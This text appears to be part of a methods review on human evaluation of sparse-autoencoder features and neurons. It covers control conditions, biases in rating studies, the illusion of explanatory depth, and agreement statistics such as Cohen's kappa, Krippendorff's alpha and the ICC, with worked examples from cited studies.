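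| Another feature's references | The strongly activating references belong to a different feature that responds to the same subject | The judge matches queries by subject |
| Matched subjects | All the references and both queries show the same subject | The judge relies on any difference in subject, whether by elimination or by matching |
| Simple rules | A computer or a researcher applies a fixed rule to the queries | The judge does no better than someone following that rule |

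For the wheel feature, for example, the third control could use references from a feature that responds to car windows. If people pick the images with wheels just as often, they are probably choosing whatever looks like a street. With matched subjects, both queries could show bicycles, one with its wheels out of view.

A study should assign people at random to the control and main conditions, screen them the same way, and use the same features in both. The usual attention checks depend on references, so a condition without references needs different checks. For this, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the wrong query in each catch trial with one made for a different unit, so that the answer was still obvious.

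A study that compares networks needs a separate baseline for each one. Subtracting the baselines means comparing two networks with four scores instead of two, which doubles the variance from individual answers. To reach the original precision, each score needs twice as many answers, so the whole study needs four times as many. Researchers who can't collect that many should at least report the raw scores next to the baselines, so that readers can try other corrections. Finding a serious flaw in a task takes far fewer people, as the 42-person pilot for MACO showed.

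## How rating studies make features look more interpretable than they are

In a rating study, a judge looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, sometimes next to a proposed label, and rates how coherent the inputs are or how well the label fits. Ratings are quick to collect and work for almost any feature. Unlike choice tasks, though, rating studies have no right answers, so experimenters can't measure how often people would be right without understanding the feature. Several common design choices also raise ratings without improving anyone's understanding.

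A judge who rates how coherent the wheel feature's nine photographs are, from 1 to 5, will probably give them a 5. If the label is "vehicles", the judge will probably rate that highly too, although it is wrong. Asking the judge whether a tyre or a rowing boat activates the feature more could expose the mistake, but the rating task doesn't include that question.

### Examples and labels that flatter the feature

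The examples that activate a feature most strongly usually make it look more consistent than it is. People did worse on choice tasks that used images with less extreme activations, and a judge who sees only the top few examples misses the confusing cases. Studies can correct this by showing examples from the whole range of activation, as *Jumping Ahead* (2024) did when comparing three kinds of SAE.

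When every example activates the feature, the judge also cannot make a false alarm. "English text" fits all the examples of a feature that responds to deadlines, but also millions of texts that don't activate it. Adding inputs that leave the feature inactive can reveal that a label is too broad. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 21 participants to name a feature from its five top images and then predict its activation on ten more, half of them random. Random images, like random intruders, make the test easy, so an experimenter also needs similar images that don't activate the feature.

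A label may fit a set of examples simply because someone wrote it to describe them. In the automated part of *Jumping Ahead*, a language model described each feature from a set of texts and then used the description to predict the feature's activations on the same texts. The model couldn't see the true activations while predicting, but a description that captured accidental details of those texts could still score well. Researchers should instead write the label from some examples and test it on others.

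A label is only weak evidence that a feature is interpretable. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), language models rated the coherence of 25 features from each of three SAEs and labelled 84%, 96% and 100% of them. People probably also find it hard to leave a feature unlabelled, and seeing someone else's label may lead them to notice only what fits it. Judges should therefore write their own description before they see the proposed one, and they should be allowed to answer "no clear pattern".

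### Judges, selection and lenient scales

Researchers tend to hope that features from their own new method look good, which can bias their ratings. Hiding which method produced each feature reduces this bias, but the examples can still reveal the method. For instance, synthetic images from different methods often have different styles. Asking judges at the end to guess which method produced each feature would show whether the blinding worked.

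Even when blinded, authors acting as judges know what kinds of feature to expect, and may see a pattern that other people wouldn't. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors rated 30 random features from each SAE. They set a fairly high bar, but expected that they would sometimes be overconfident about features with several meanings and sometimes miss abstract patterns. So it isn't certain that authors are more generous than outsiders. Having outsiders rate some of the same features would settle the question for a particular study.

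The choice of features can affect ratings as much as the choice of judge. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports crowd workers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Its circuits are groups of neurons or features that the researchers identified as important for a particular task.

| What the crowd workers rated | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random neurons | 32.6 |
| Neurons from the circuit for the first task | 30.2 |
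| Random SAE features | 52.8 |
| SAE features from the circuit for the first task | 62.3 |
| SAE features from the circuit for the second task | 81.5 |

Random SAE features scored 20 points higher than random neurons. Features from the second task's circuit scored 81.5, almost 29 points higher than random features, so someone who saw only that score would greatly overestimate how interpretable the typical feature is. However, neurons from a circuit scored no better than random neurons, so selection doesn't always raise the ratings.

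People also differ in how generously they use a rating scale, just as they do in yes/no tasks. Suppose the answers for 100 features are 45 "yes", 30 "maybe" and 25 "no". A researcher could report that 45% are interpretable, or 75% if "maybe" counts. Deciding in advance whether it counts, and publishing all three figures, prevents the researcher from picking the more flattering result. Giving judges an example of what deserves each rating should make them more consistent, but if the standard is lenient, their ratings will still be generous.

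### One author's ratings in 2023

An influential early study of SAE features, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in 2023, dealt with some of these problems. One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons from a one-layer language model without knowing which were which. The researchers thought earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples, so they divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals, sampled from all of them and scored the intervals separately, 412 in total.

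The rater first formed an interpretation from the examples and from the words that the feature made the model more likely to produce next. The score was the sum of five parts.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident are you in the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |
| How well do the strongly activating words fit it? | 0 to 5 |
| How well do the words that become more likely fit it? | 0 to 3 |
| If some of those don't fit, is there a clear gap in size between the effects on words that fit and words that don't? | 0 or 1 |
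| How specific is the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |

The highest possible total is 14, because the fourth question applies only when some words don't fit. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any interpretation. The researchers regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable, a cutoff they called very subjective. Confidence and specificity together provide up to six points, so if a rater is confident in a precise interpretation, the feature needs only three more points for fit to pass the cutoff, even if the interpretation is wrong.

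Blinding made it harder for the rater to favour the features, and sampling across the range meant that the result did not depend only on the strongest examples. The sampling also showed that the interpretations fitted the higher intervals better than the lower ones. But the rater had helped write the rubric, formed each interpretation from the material used to score it, and saw no inputs on which the feature was inactive. The blinding may also have been incomplete, since SAE features are usually active on far fewer words than neurons are, and an experienced rater could notice the difference.

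The study also left out 460 of the SAE's 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. If 80% of the remaining features were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, 71% of all 4,096 would be interpretable.

The comparison with neurons is more convincing than the absolute scores. The same person applied the same rubric to both, so a generous rater would have been generous to neurons too. A difference between 12 and 0 is too large to explain by a slight preference for features. But a median of 12 from one author isn't good evidence that other people would understand the typical feature.

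### Later blinded ratings

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used more raters to test a new kind of SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Five people rated 150 features from one language model, and seven rated 192 from another. They saw random features in random order, without knowing which SAE each came from, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. However, they were told to consider the highest-activating examples in particular.

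Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored the answers 2, 1 and 0. They then paired each rating of a Gated feature with the same person's rating of a standard feature from the same part of the same model. If a lenient rater adds half a point to both, the difference stays the same. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.060). The researchers concluded that Gated features were at least comparable to standard ones, but couldn't say whether Gated features were better.

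The average advantage may not apply to every part of the network. It was 0.40 (p = 0.003) in one of the three parts studied and close to zero in the other two. The 0.40 result would remain significant after a correction for three tests, but it came from a follow-up analysis and needs replication. The blinding was also incomplete. Because of a technical problem, people rated one group of features separately and knew which part of the model these came from. They still didn't know which kind of SAE had produced each feature, so this shouldn't have favoured either kind.

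*Jumping Ahead*, by several of the same researchers, improved the examples by drawing them from the full range of activation. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for 405 ratings in total. The three kinds of SAE received similar ratings. But with 135 ratings per kind, the difference between two percentages has a margin of error of up to 12 points, so the study could easily have missed a difference of five or ten points. The raters might also have been too generous to all the SAEs, which a comparison between them couldn't reveal.

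Some newer studies use ratings to evaluate other tools. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience of SAEs rated how plausible an automated system's interpretations of 40 features were, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. When a rating of 4 or higher counted as a pass, one researcher agreed with the system on 38 features and the other on 37. This agreement is close, but the sample was chosen to include features with low, middle and high scores, and it is easier to agree about clear successes and failures than about borderline cases. If people's ratings are too high, an automated score that matches them will be too high as well.

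*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used blinded ratings to compare three ways of making synthetic images of a feature. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four images for each of 100 random SAE features, rated how clearly the images shared a meaning, and described that meaning. The paper's own method had the highest ratings and the most consistent descriptions, which is good evidence that its images are clearer, but not that they are accurate. A method that turned every wheel feature into four clear images of lorries would also get high ratings and consistent descriptions. Testing accuracy would take a choice task.

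### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of their own understanding, a more basic problem that better sampling and blinding can't fix. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with everyday objects such as zips and can openers. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings had fallen.

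This "illusion of explanatory depth" was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. If the same is true of features, people may be fairly good at judging whether they know a feature's name but overestimate how well they could predict its response when the spokes of a wheel are painted out. This is only an inference, because nobody in these experiments judged neural networks. Still, it suggests having judges explain a feature and answer a test question before they rate their understanding. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion, so a single practice explanation might make judges more careful about all later features.

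Expertise may offer little protection against overestimating one's own understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that scientists usually understand less than they believe, and that a model that predicts well can strengthen the illusion. In one of its examples, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable, but his verbal explanation was wrong and would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Similarly, someone who mistakes the wheel feature for a vehicle feature can be right about how it responds to some inputs, but their explanation would give wrong answers for others.

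A 2026 study of vision models by Colin and colleagues shows directly that confidence can mislead. When participants described features, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 ranked last of the six models in the click task and in how well different people's descriptions agreed, and second to last in how well the descriptions fitted the images.

For the other five models, ranking by confidence produces almost the same order as ranking by click score, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Confidence may therefore be informative in many cases and badly wrong in a few. A researcher who collects only ratings would see a case like DINOv2 as a success. The average confidence ratings for all six models lay between 3.38 and 3.68, so even a small misjudgment could change the order.

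Impressions can also be too pessimistic. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive synthetic images seemed as explanations of photographs that strongly activated a unit. The answers varied widely between people and were neutral on average. But people who saw such images in the choice task did much better than chance, so the images were more useful than people thought. After participants did the task, their impressions improved significantly for only one of the three units tested. Even so, most of the usual design choices push ratings upwards.

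### One direction with several apparent meanings

Judges can agree on a clear pattern in the top examples and still be wrong about the feature, because the pattern may depend on which dataset the examples came from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each pattern seems obvious, and a researcher with only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt it.

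Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also tested how easily people see patterns by mixing three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the top sentences for neurons, the top sentences for random directions, and random sentences. Two judges examined each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random.

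| Source of the ten sentences | Both judges saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

With only one judge, the study would have reported a pattern in about 33% of the random sets. Requiring both judges to see a pattern reduced this to 14%, which is a good reason not to rely on a single judge. But even two judges couldn't distinguish neurons from random directions, which were not trained to represent anything.

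Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion largely to how the model arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along almost any direction will probably have something in common. Each dataset's sentences also occupy their own region, so the top ten come from a different region in each dataset. The judges' mistakes explain only part of the result, because the top sentences really were similar. However, what those sentences share isn't necessarily what the direction represents everywhere.

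Some meanings carried over between datasets. The researchers counted how often a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only about 7% of pairs in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections.

The study tested neurons and random directions, not SAE features. SAE features may do better, but a rating based on one dataset can't show whether they do. A stronger test would check descriptions that people wrote from news articles on novels or computer code.

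### Features from networks that have learned nothing

A person may understand a feature correctly even though it reflects nothing the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they replaced with random numbers. Another language model described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the task with highlighted words. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores differed more for smaller models.

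The test could detect a complete lack of structure. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the numbers that represent each word with new random ones every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. Unlike this control, a random network still treats the same word the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that responds to "file", for example, and "the word file" will describe it accurately.

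Heap and colleagues found that features from the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few words. Features became less tied to single words in deeper layers of the trained network, but not in those of the randomised ones. So both sets of features may have been easy to describe, as their scores suggested. The problem is only with using the scores as evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned, as researchers often want to do.

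These scores came from a language model, so they don't show how people would rate the same features. The Anthropic researchers had looked at this informally in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many features for single words but could make little sense of the rest. A blinded version would have people rate a mix of features from trained and randomised networks. It should also report single-word features separately, because a dictionary full of them could get high ratings without containing any more abstract features.

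The opposite control is to keep the trained network and randomise the SAE. *Jumping Ahead* included this in its automated test, where the random SAE did much worse than the trained ones but still better than zero. The human raters never saw features from it, so it's unclear how many they would have called interpretable.

### Similar texts that leave the feature inactive

Even a label that fits every activating example may be too broad. Suppose every text that activates a feature mentions a deadline, but the feature stays inactive on half of all texts that mention one. A judge who sees only the activating texts can't tell that the label "deadlines" is too broad.

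Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new texts activated the feature. They didn't give the model a description of the feature, so a badly worded one couldn't affect the result. In a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

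Tian and colleagues tested whether the new texts were too different from a feature's real examples to activate it. They had people compare texts with the examples, without telling them where each text came from. People rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 to be unrelated. This suggests that most of the failures were due to the features rather than to how the texts were written.

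The 6% figure may not hold for the whole SAE. The researchers had to exclude almost 80% of the features they sampled because the features were too rare or stopped responding when the texts were shortened. The remaining features may be simpler than average. They also found that larger SAEs activated less reliably on similar text, so the problem could grow as SAEs get larger.

Choice tasks usually miss this problem too. If the inactive query is a random text, it will rarely contain a deadline, and someone who has learned "deadlines" will choose correctly. To detect the problem, experimenters would have to include texts about deadlines that leave the feature inactive. People who had understood the examples perfectly would then get some of these trials wrong, because the feature doesn't follow the rule that its examples suggest.

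### What ratings are good for

Ratings work best when the question is about people's impressions or about something they can see directly. Tian and colleagues, for example, asked only whether a text resembled other texts, and they included cases with known answers. People rated 96% of the texts that really activated the feature as closely related or indistinguishable, and all 16 texts written for other features as weakly related or unrelated. These results show that the judges could do the task, so their ratings of the 62 uncertain texts are informative.

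Studies of coherence can use this design by mixing in sets of random inputs and counting a "yes" to one of them as a false alarm. If judges see a pattern in 80% of the real sets and 33% of the random ones, d′ is about 1.3. This measures how well they can tell a feature's examples from a random collection, but not whether they have found the right pattern. Sets from random directions or a randomised network would be a stricter comparison.

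Ratings are also useful for comparing two methods when the same people rate features from both without knowing which is which, as in the Gated SAE study. Ratings also take little effort, so they can help researchers decide what to test next. A researcher with 1,000 features could collect a rating and a short description for each, then run prediction trials on 50 with high ratings and 50 with low ones. The trials on high-rated features would show how often a convincing pattern is wrong, and those on low-rated features would show how often people can recognise a feature that they thought made no sense.

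## Measuring agreement between judges

Rating studies have no answer key, so researchers often report how much the judges agree as evidence that the ratings mean something. If two judges give opposite answers about a feature, at least one is wrong, but judges can also agree and all be wrong. They may agree because the feature is clear or because they share a shortcut, such as picking whichever image shows a street. Researchers can't tell which from the agreement figure alone, so they still need control conditions.

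### Agreement beyond chance

Some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two judges sort the same items into categories:

κ = (pₒ − p꜀)/(1 − p꜀)

Here pₒ is the proportion of items on which the judges agree. The chance agreement, p꜀, is the proportion on which they would agree if each judge used every category as often as before but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

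Suppose two judges each call 90 of 100 features interpretable.

| | Judge 2: interpretable | Judge 2: not interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: interpretable | 82 | 8 |
| Judge 1: not interpretable | 8 | 2 |

Suppose two judges each call 90 of 100 features interpretable, and they agree on 84 features. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02/0.18 = 0.11. If both judges had called half of the features interpretable and still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.68.

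*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this prevalence problem. Two examiners judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because almost every eye passed. When the researchers rebalanced the data without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

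A low kappa of this kind partly reflects real disagreement about which features are uninterpretable. In the example with 100 features, at least one judge called 18 of them uninterpretable, but both judges did so for only two. The data support the claim that most features seem interpretable to both people, but not a list of the uninterpretable ones.

### What to report beside kappa

The most useful addition is the full table of counts, from which readers can calculate everything else. Kowalska and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for each answer. If a is the number of items both judges accept, d is the number both reject, and b and c are the counts for the two kinds of disagreement, then positive agreement is 2a/(2a + b + c) and negative agreement is 2d/(2d + b + c). In the example, these are 91% and 20%, so the judges agree much less on which items to reject than on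 which to accept.

They suggest several other figures to help readers interpret kappa:

| Figure | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence index | How unequal the two kinds of agreement are, (a − d)/N | 0.80 |
| Bias index | How much more often one judge says "yes" than the other | 0 |
| Maximum kappa | The highest kappa possible given how often each judge says "yes" | 1 |
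| Adjusted kappa (PABAK) | Kappa if chance agreement were 50%, or 2pₒ − 1 | 0.68 |

The adjusted kappa can't replace kappa because it only puts raw agreement on a different scale. Gwet's AC1 can't replace it either. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found AC1 to be much steadier than kappa when one answer is common, but AC1 is 0.80 in the example, which would hide that the judges almost never agree on the uninterpretable features.

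Kappa also needs a confidence interval. With 100 features, the interval for 0.11 runs from about −0.14 to 0.36.

Because kappa depends on how common each answer is, it also depends on how researchers choose the features. The two researchers who rated a deliberately varied sample of 40 features for *From Input to Output* agreed on 92.5% of their pass-or-fail decisions, which gave a kappa of 0.83. If they had agreed just as often on a sample in which each passed 90% of the features, kappa would have been 0.58.

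The two judges also chose one of three labels for how each feature's effect on the output relates to what activates it. They agreed on 70% of these labels, with a kappa of 0.58, which implies a chance agreement of about 29%. Chance agreement would have been at least 33% if both judges had used the labels in the same proportions. They therefore used them in different proportions, so their disagreements were partly systematic.

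Raw agreement between people and a language model needs the same scrutiny. The model in *C²R* matched human predictions 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74. If people and the model each predicted "inactive" for 98% of the texts, chance agreement would be 96% and kappa would be 0.31. With the same raw agreement, kappa would be 0.95 if each predicted "inactive" for half of the texts.

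### Many judges, missing answers and numerical scores

Cohen's kappa compares two judges. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges, allows for missing answers and can treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. It is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between answers about the same feature, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two answers in the data. For numerical ratings, the disagreement is the squared difference.

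| Feature | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | no answer |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The average squared difference within a feature is 0.67 for A, 1 for B and 0.67 for C. Weighting these by the number of answers for each feature gives a Dₒ of 0.75. The average squared difference across all pairs of the eight answers, Dₑ, is 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.75/4 = 0.81. A common rule is not to draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

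The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between features:

ICC = variance between features/(variance between features + variance within features)

Researchers who report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) have to say which version they used. Suppose one judge rates four features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The "consistency" ICC is 1, because the judges rank and space the features identically. The "absolute agreement" ICC is 0.77, because the one-point difference counts as error. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, since a gap between them shows that some judges are systematically stricter than others. If different judges rated different features, researchers can use a one-way ICC, which doesn't separate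 strictness from other error.

An ICC can also describe either one judge's scores or the average of several judges' scores, and the two values can differ greatly. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people rated explanations of network components on seven qualities. The ICC averaged 0.07 for a single judge and 0.38 for the mean of all nine. Alpha was 0.02, but 78% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale, which the paper calls strong practical agreement. The paper attributes the low coefficients to experts being stricter than beginners.

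Neither argument is convincing. An alpha near zero means that two ratings of the same explanation differed about as much as two ratings of different explanations. Two ratings can easily be within one point of each other when most ratings are around 4. The experts' average was only 0.41 points below the beginners'. If the three experience groups were the same size, the gaps between them would account for about 6% of the average squared difference between judges. Individual judges may have differed more in strictness, which the consistency ICC would show. The explanations may also have been similar in quality, leaving few differences for the judges to agree about.

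### From single answers to average scores

A feature's average score can be reliable even when judges agree poorly on single trials. In the earlier planning example, people were right 80% of the time and the features' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, of which 0.15² = 0.0225 comes from differences between features. The reliability of one answer is 0.0225/0.16 = 0.14.

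The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k answers from the reliability of one, r₁:

rₖ = k·r₁/[1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

With 30 answers, reliability rises from 0.14 to 0.83. The random errors largely cancel out, while the differences between features remain.

Researchers don't usually know the true spread, but they can estimate reliability by randomly dividing each feature's answers into two halves, calculating a score from each half and correlating the two sets of scores across features. In this example the correlation would be about 0.71, which is the reliability of 15 answers. Applying the formula with k = 2 gives 2 × 0.71/1.71 = 0.83 for all 30. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more stable.

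How researchers split the answers into halves affects what the result measures. If several people judged the same pair of images and their answers end up in both halves, an unusually easy pair will raise both scores. The result then shows how well the scores would repeat with new people but the same images. To include variation between images, researchers should keep all answers about one pair in the same half.

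### How reliability limits correlations with automated scores

Noise in human scores also limits how well an automated measure can match them. The correlation we expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of automated scores)

For an automated measure that captures the true scores perfectly and without noise, the limit is the square root of the human reliability.

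| Answers per feature | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

A correlation of 0.55 would therefore be excellent with three answers per feature but disappointing with 30. This is why the correlation of 0.80 between the machine interpretability score and human scores for individual units was close to the best possible.

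Noise in people's judgments doesn't explain every low correlation. Hoyle and colleagues compared each person's topic scores with the average of everyone else's and found a mean correlation of 0.75. With 15 judges per topic, this implies a correlation of about 0.59 between two individuals and a reliability of 0.96 for the average of all 15. An accurate automated score could have had a correlation of about 0.98 with that average, but none of the main ones exceeded 0.48 on the rating task.

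Automated scores can be unreliable too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 SAE features from a small language model after drawing new activating examples at random. The ICC was 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing, the two tasks that test a description on texts. Even if detection measured the right thing, its expected correlation with human scores of reliability 0.83 would be at most the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, or about 0.38. Averaging over ten draws would raise detection's reliability to about 0.68.

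The ten features that scored highest on detection in one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random selections would. This instability is easy to miss because average scores for a whole SAE hardly changed. Van der Ben and colleagues also found low reliability when they changed the collection of texts. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between texts, because a feature can have a clear meaning in news articles but not in computer code.

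### Agreement with a rule that ignores the feature

In their 2021 experiment with partly covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of participants who had seen the same query images. The average kappas were at most 0.40, which they describe as systematic agreement with plenty of room for subjective decisions. If both people chose each side equally often, a kappa of 0.40 would mean they made the same choice in 70% of trials.

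They also compared participants with the simple rules. Participants agreed most with the saliency rule, which is based on where people look and ignores the unit. People can therefore agree with this rule, and so with each other, without understanding anything about the unit.

People can agree more with a rule than with one another because only the people's choices contain random errors. If two people each follow the rule in 70% of trials and independently choose the other image in the rest, each person's kappa with the rule is 0.40. Their kappa with each other is only 0.16, because they make the same choice in 58% of trials.

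Zimmermann and colleagues note another possible explanation, which is that the network may have learned to respond to the same parts of images that people look at. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by examining the trials in which the rule gives the wrong answer. If people agree on the wrong answer in those trials, they are probably all using the rule.

Participants who saw photographs as references agreed with each other more than those who saw synthetic images, perhaps because photographs are more familiar. But both groups chose correctly about two-thirds of the time, so the greater agreement wasn't a sign of better understanding.

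### A high correlation from a few prompts

Paulo and Belrose report a correlation of 0.87 between two human judges' scores in their intruder task. This came from 40 features, with only three to five trials for each. At the study's average accuracy of 65%, a score based on four trials has a standard error of

√(0.65 × 0.35/4) ≈ 0.24

A judge could easily score 50% on one feature and 75% on an equally difficult one, so it is surprising that the judges' scores matched so well.

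One explanation is that the features varied widely in difficulty. If some are nearly always easy and others nearly impossible, even four trials are enough to tell them apart. The table shows the correlation we would expect if the judges were equally able and each saw four different trials per feature.

| Standard deviation of features' true accuracy | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.31 |
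| 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.38 | 0.87 |

Accuracy varied widely across the main set of 56 features, with a third above 80% and one in seven below 30%. A plausible distribution with these proportions has a standard deviation of about 0.25, which would produce a correlation of 0.60. The widest spread consistent with those proportions and the 65% average would raise the expected correlation to about 0.85. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.87, since the 95% confidence interval for 0.87 with 40 features runs from about 0.77 to 0.93.

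The 40 features may have been more varied than the main set. Or both judges may have seen the same trials, which the paper doesn't specify. Their scores would then match partly because the same intruders were obvious or misleading to both. With a standard deviation of 0.25, reaching 0.87 would require the judges to be right and wrong on mostly the same trials, with a kappa of about 0.76. Both judges were also study authors, so they may have used similar strategies, including looking at how the highlights were arranged.

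The correlation between the two judges' scores is good evidence that they found the same material easy, but weaker evidence that four trials measure a feature reliably. Repeating the study with different trials for each judge would test that directly. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's, so a study with a single judge could have given quite different impressions of the model depending on which judge it used.

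### Agreement between written descriptions

Kappa doesn't suit free text, because "wheel" and "tyre" are different answers with nearly the same meaning. Colin and colleagues instead measured agreement by averaging the cosine similarity between every pair of descriptions of the same feature. The median score ranged from 0.43 for DINOv2 to 0.52 for ViT-B, the larger supervised model.

These figures are not corrected for chance, and even descriptions of different features are somewhat similar, especially if they all mention animals. Alpha can correct for this because it works with any measure of disagreement, including one minus the similarity. Suppose descriptions of the same feature have an average similarity of 0.52. If the average across all pairs of descriptions is 0.20, alpha is 1 − 0.48/0.80 = 0.40. For a model whose features are mostly about animals, the average across all pairs might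 be 0.30, which would lower alpha to 0.31.

With two or three descriptions per feature, average agreement can be used to compare models but gives little information about any one feature. To judge a single feature, researchers need to collect more descriptions and read them. "Wheel" and "round thing" may be two attempts at the same idea, or they may lead to different predictions about whether the feature responds to a wall clock.

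### When disagreement is informative

Averaging several answers makes sense if disagreements are mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues compared a simple average, a majority vote and a method based on Bayes' rule. The Bayesian method assumes that each worker independently makes a mistake 13% of the time. Under that assumption, if 1% of images show a lizard and two workers say that a particular image does, the probability that they are right is 31%. If the second worker repeats the first one's mistakes, for example by also mistaking newts for lizards, the second answer adds no information and the probability is 6%.

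The 13% error rate comes from clear concepts such as lizards, for which it is reasonable to treat disagreement as error. This is less reasonable when a feature's examples support two interpretations. If half of the judges think a feature responds to wheels and half think it responds to vehicles, their average score on trials with a tyre and a rowing boat will be 50%, the same as if everyone had guessed.

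A researcher can distinguish the two cases by giving each judge several trials about the same feature. With four trials, a judge who guesses has a 12.5% chance of choosing the same object, tyre or boat, every time. If nine out of ten judges are this consistent, they have definite but conflicting ideas about the feature. The researcher should then report how many judges hold each idea and check which one the network's activations support.

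Confidence ratings can help researchers interpret written descriptions. Colin and colleagues take low agreement with low confidence as a sign that a feature is ambiguous, and high confidence in a description that doesn't fit the images as a mistake. Interviews can help explain why judges disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of experts' ratings of AI safety in mental health, researchers used the ICC and alpha to find where the experts disagreed, then interviewed them to learn whether the differences came from measurement error or from different professional approaches. In a feature study, averaging the answers of a birdwatcher and a lay judge could hide that a feature is clear to people with the right knowledge.
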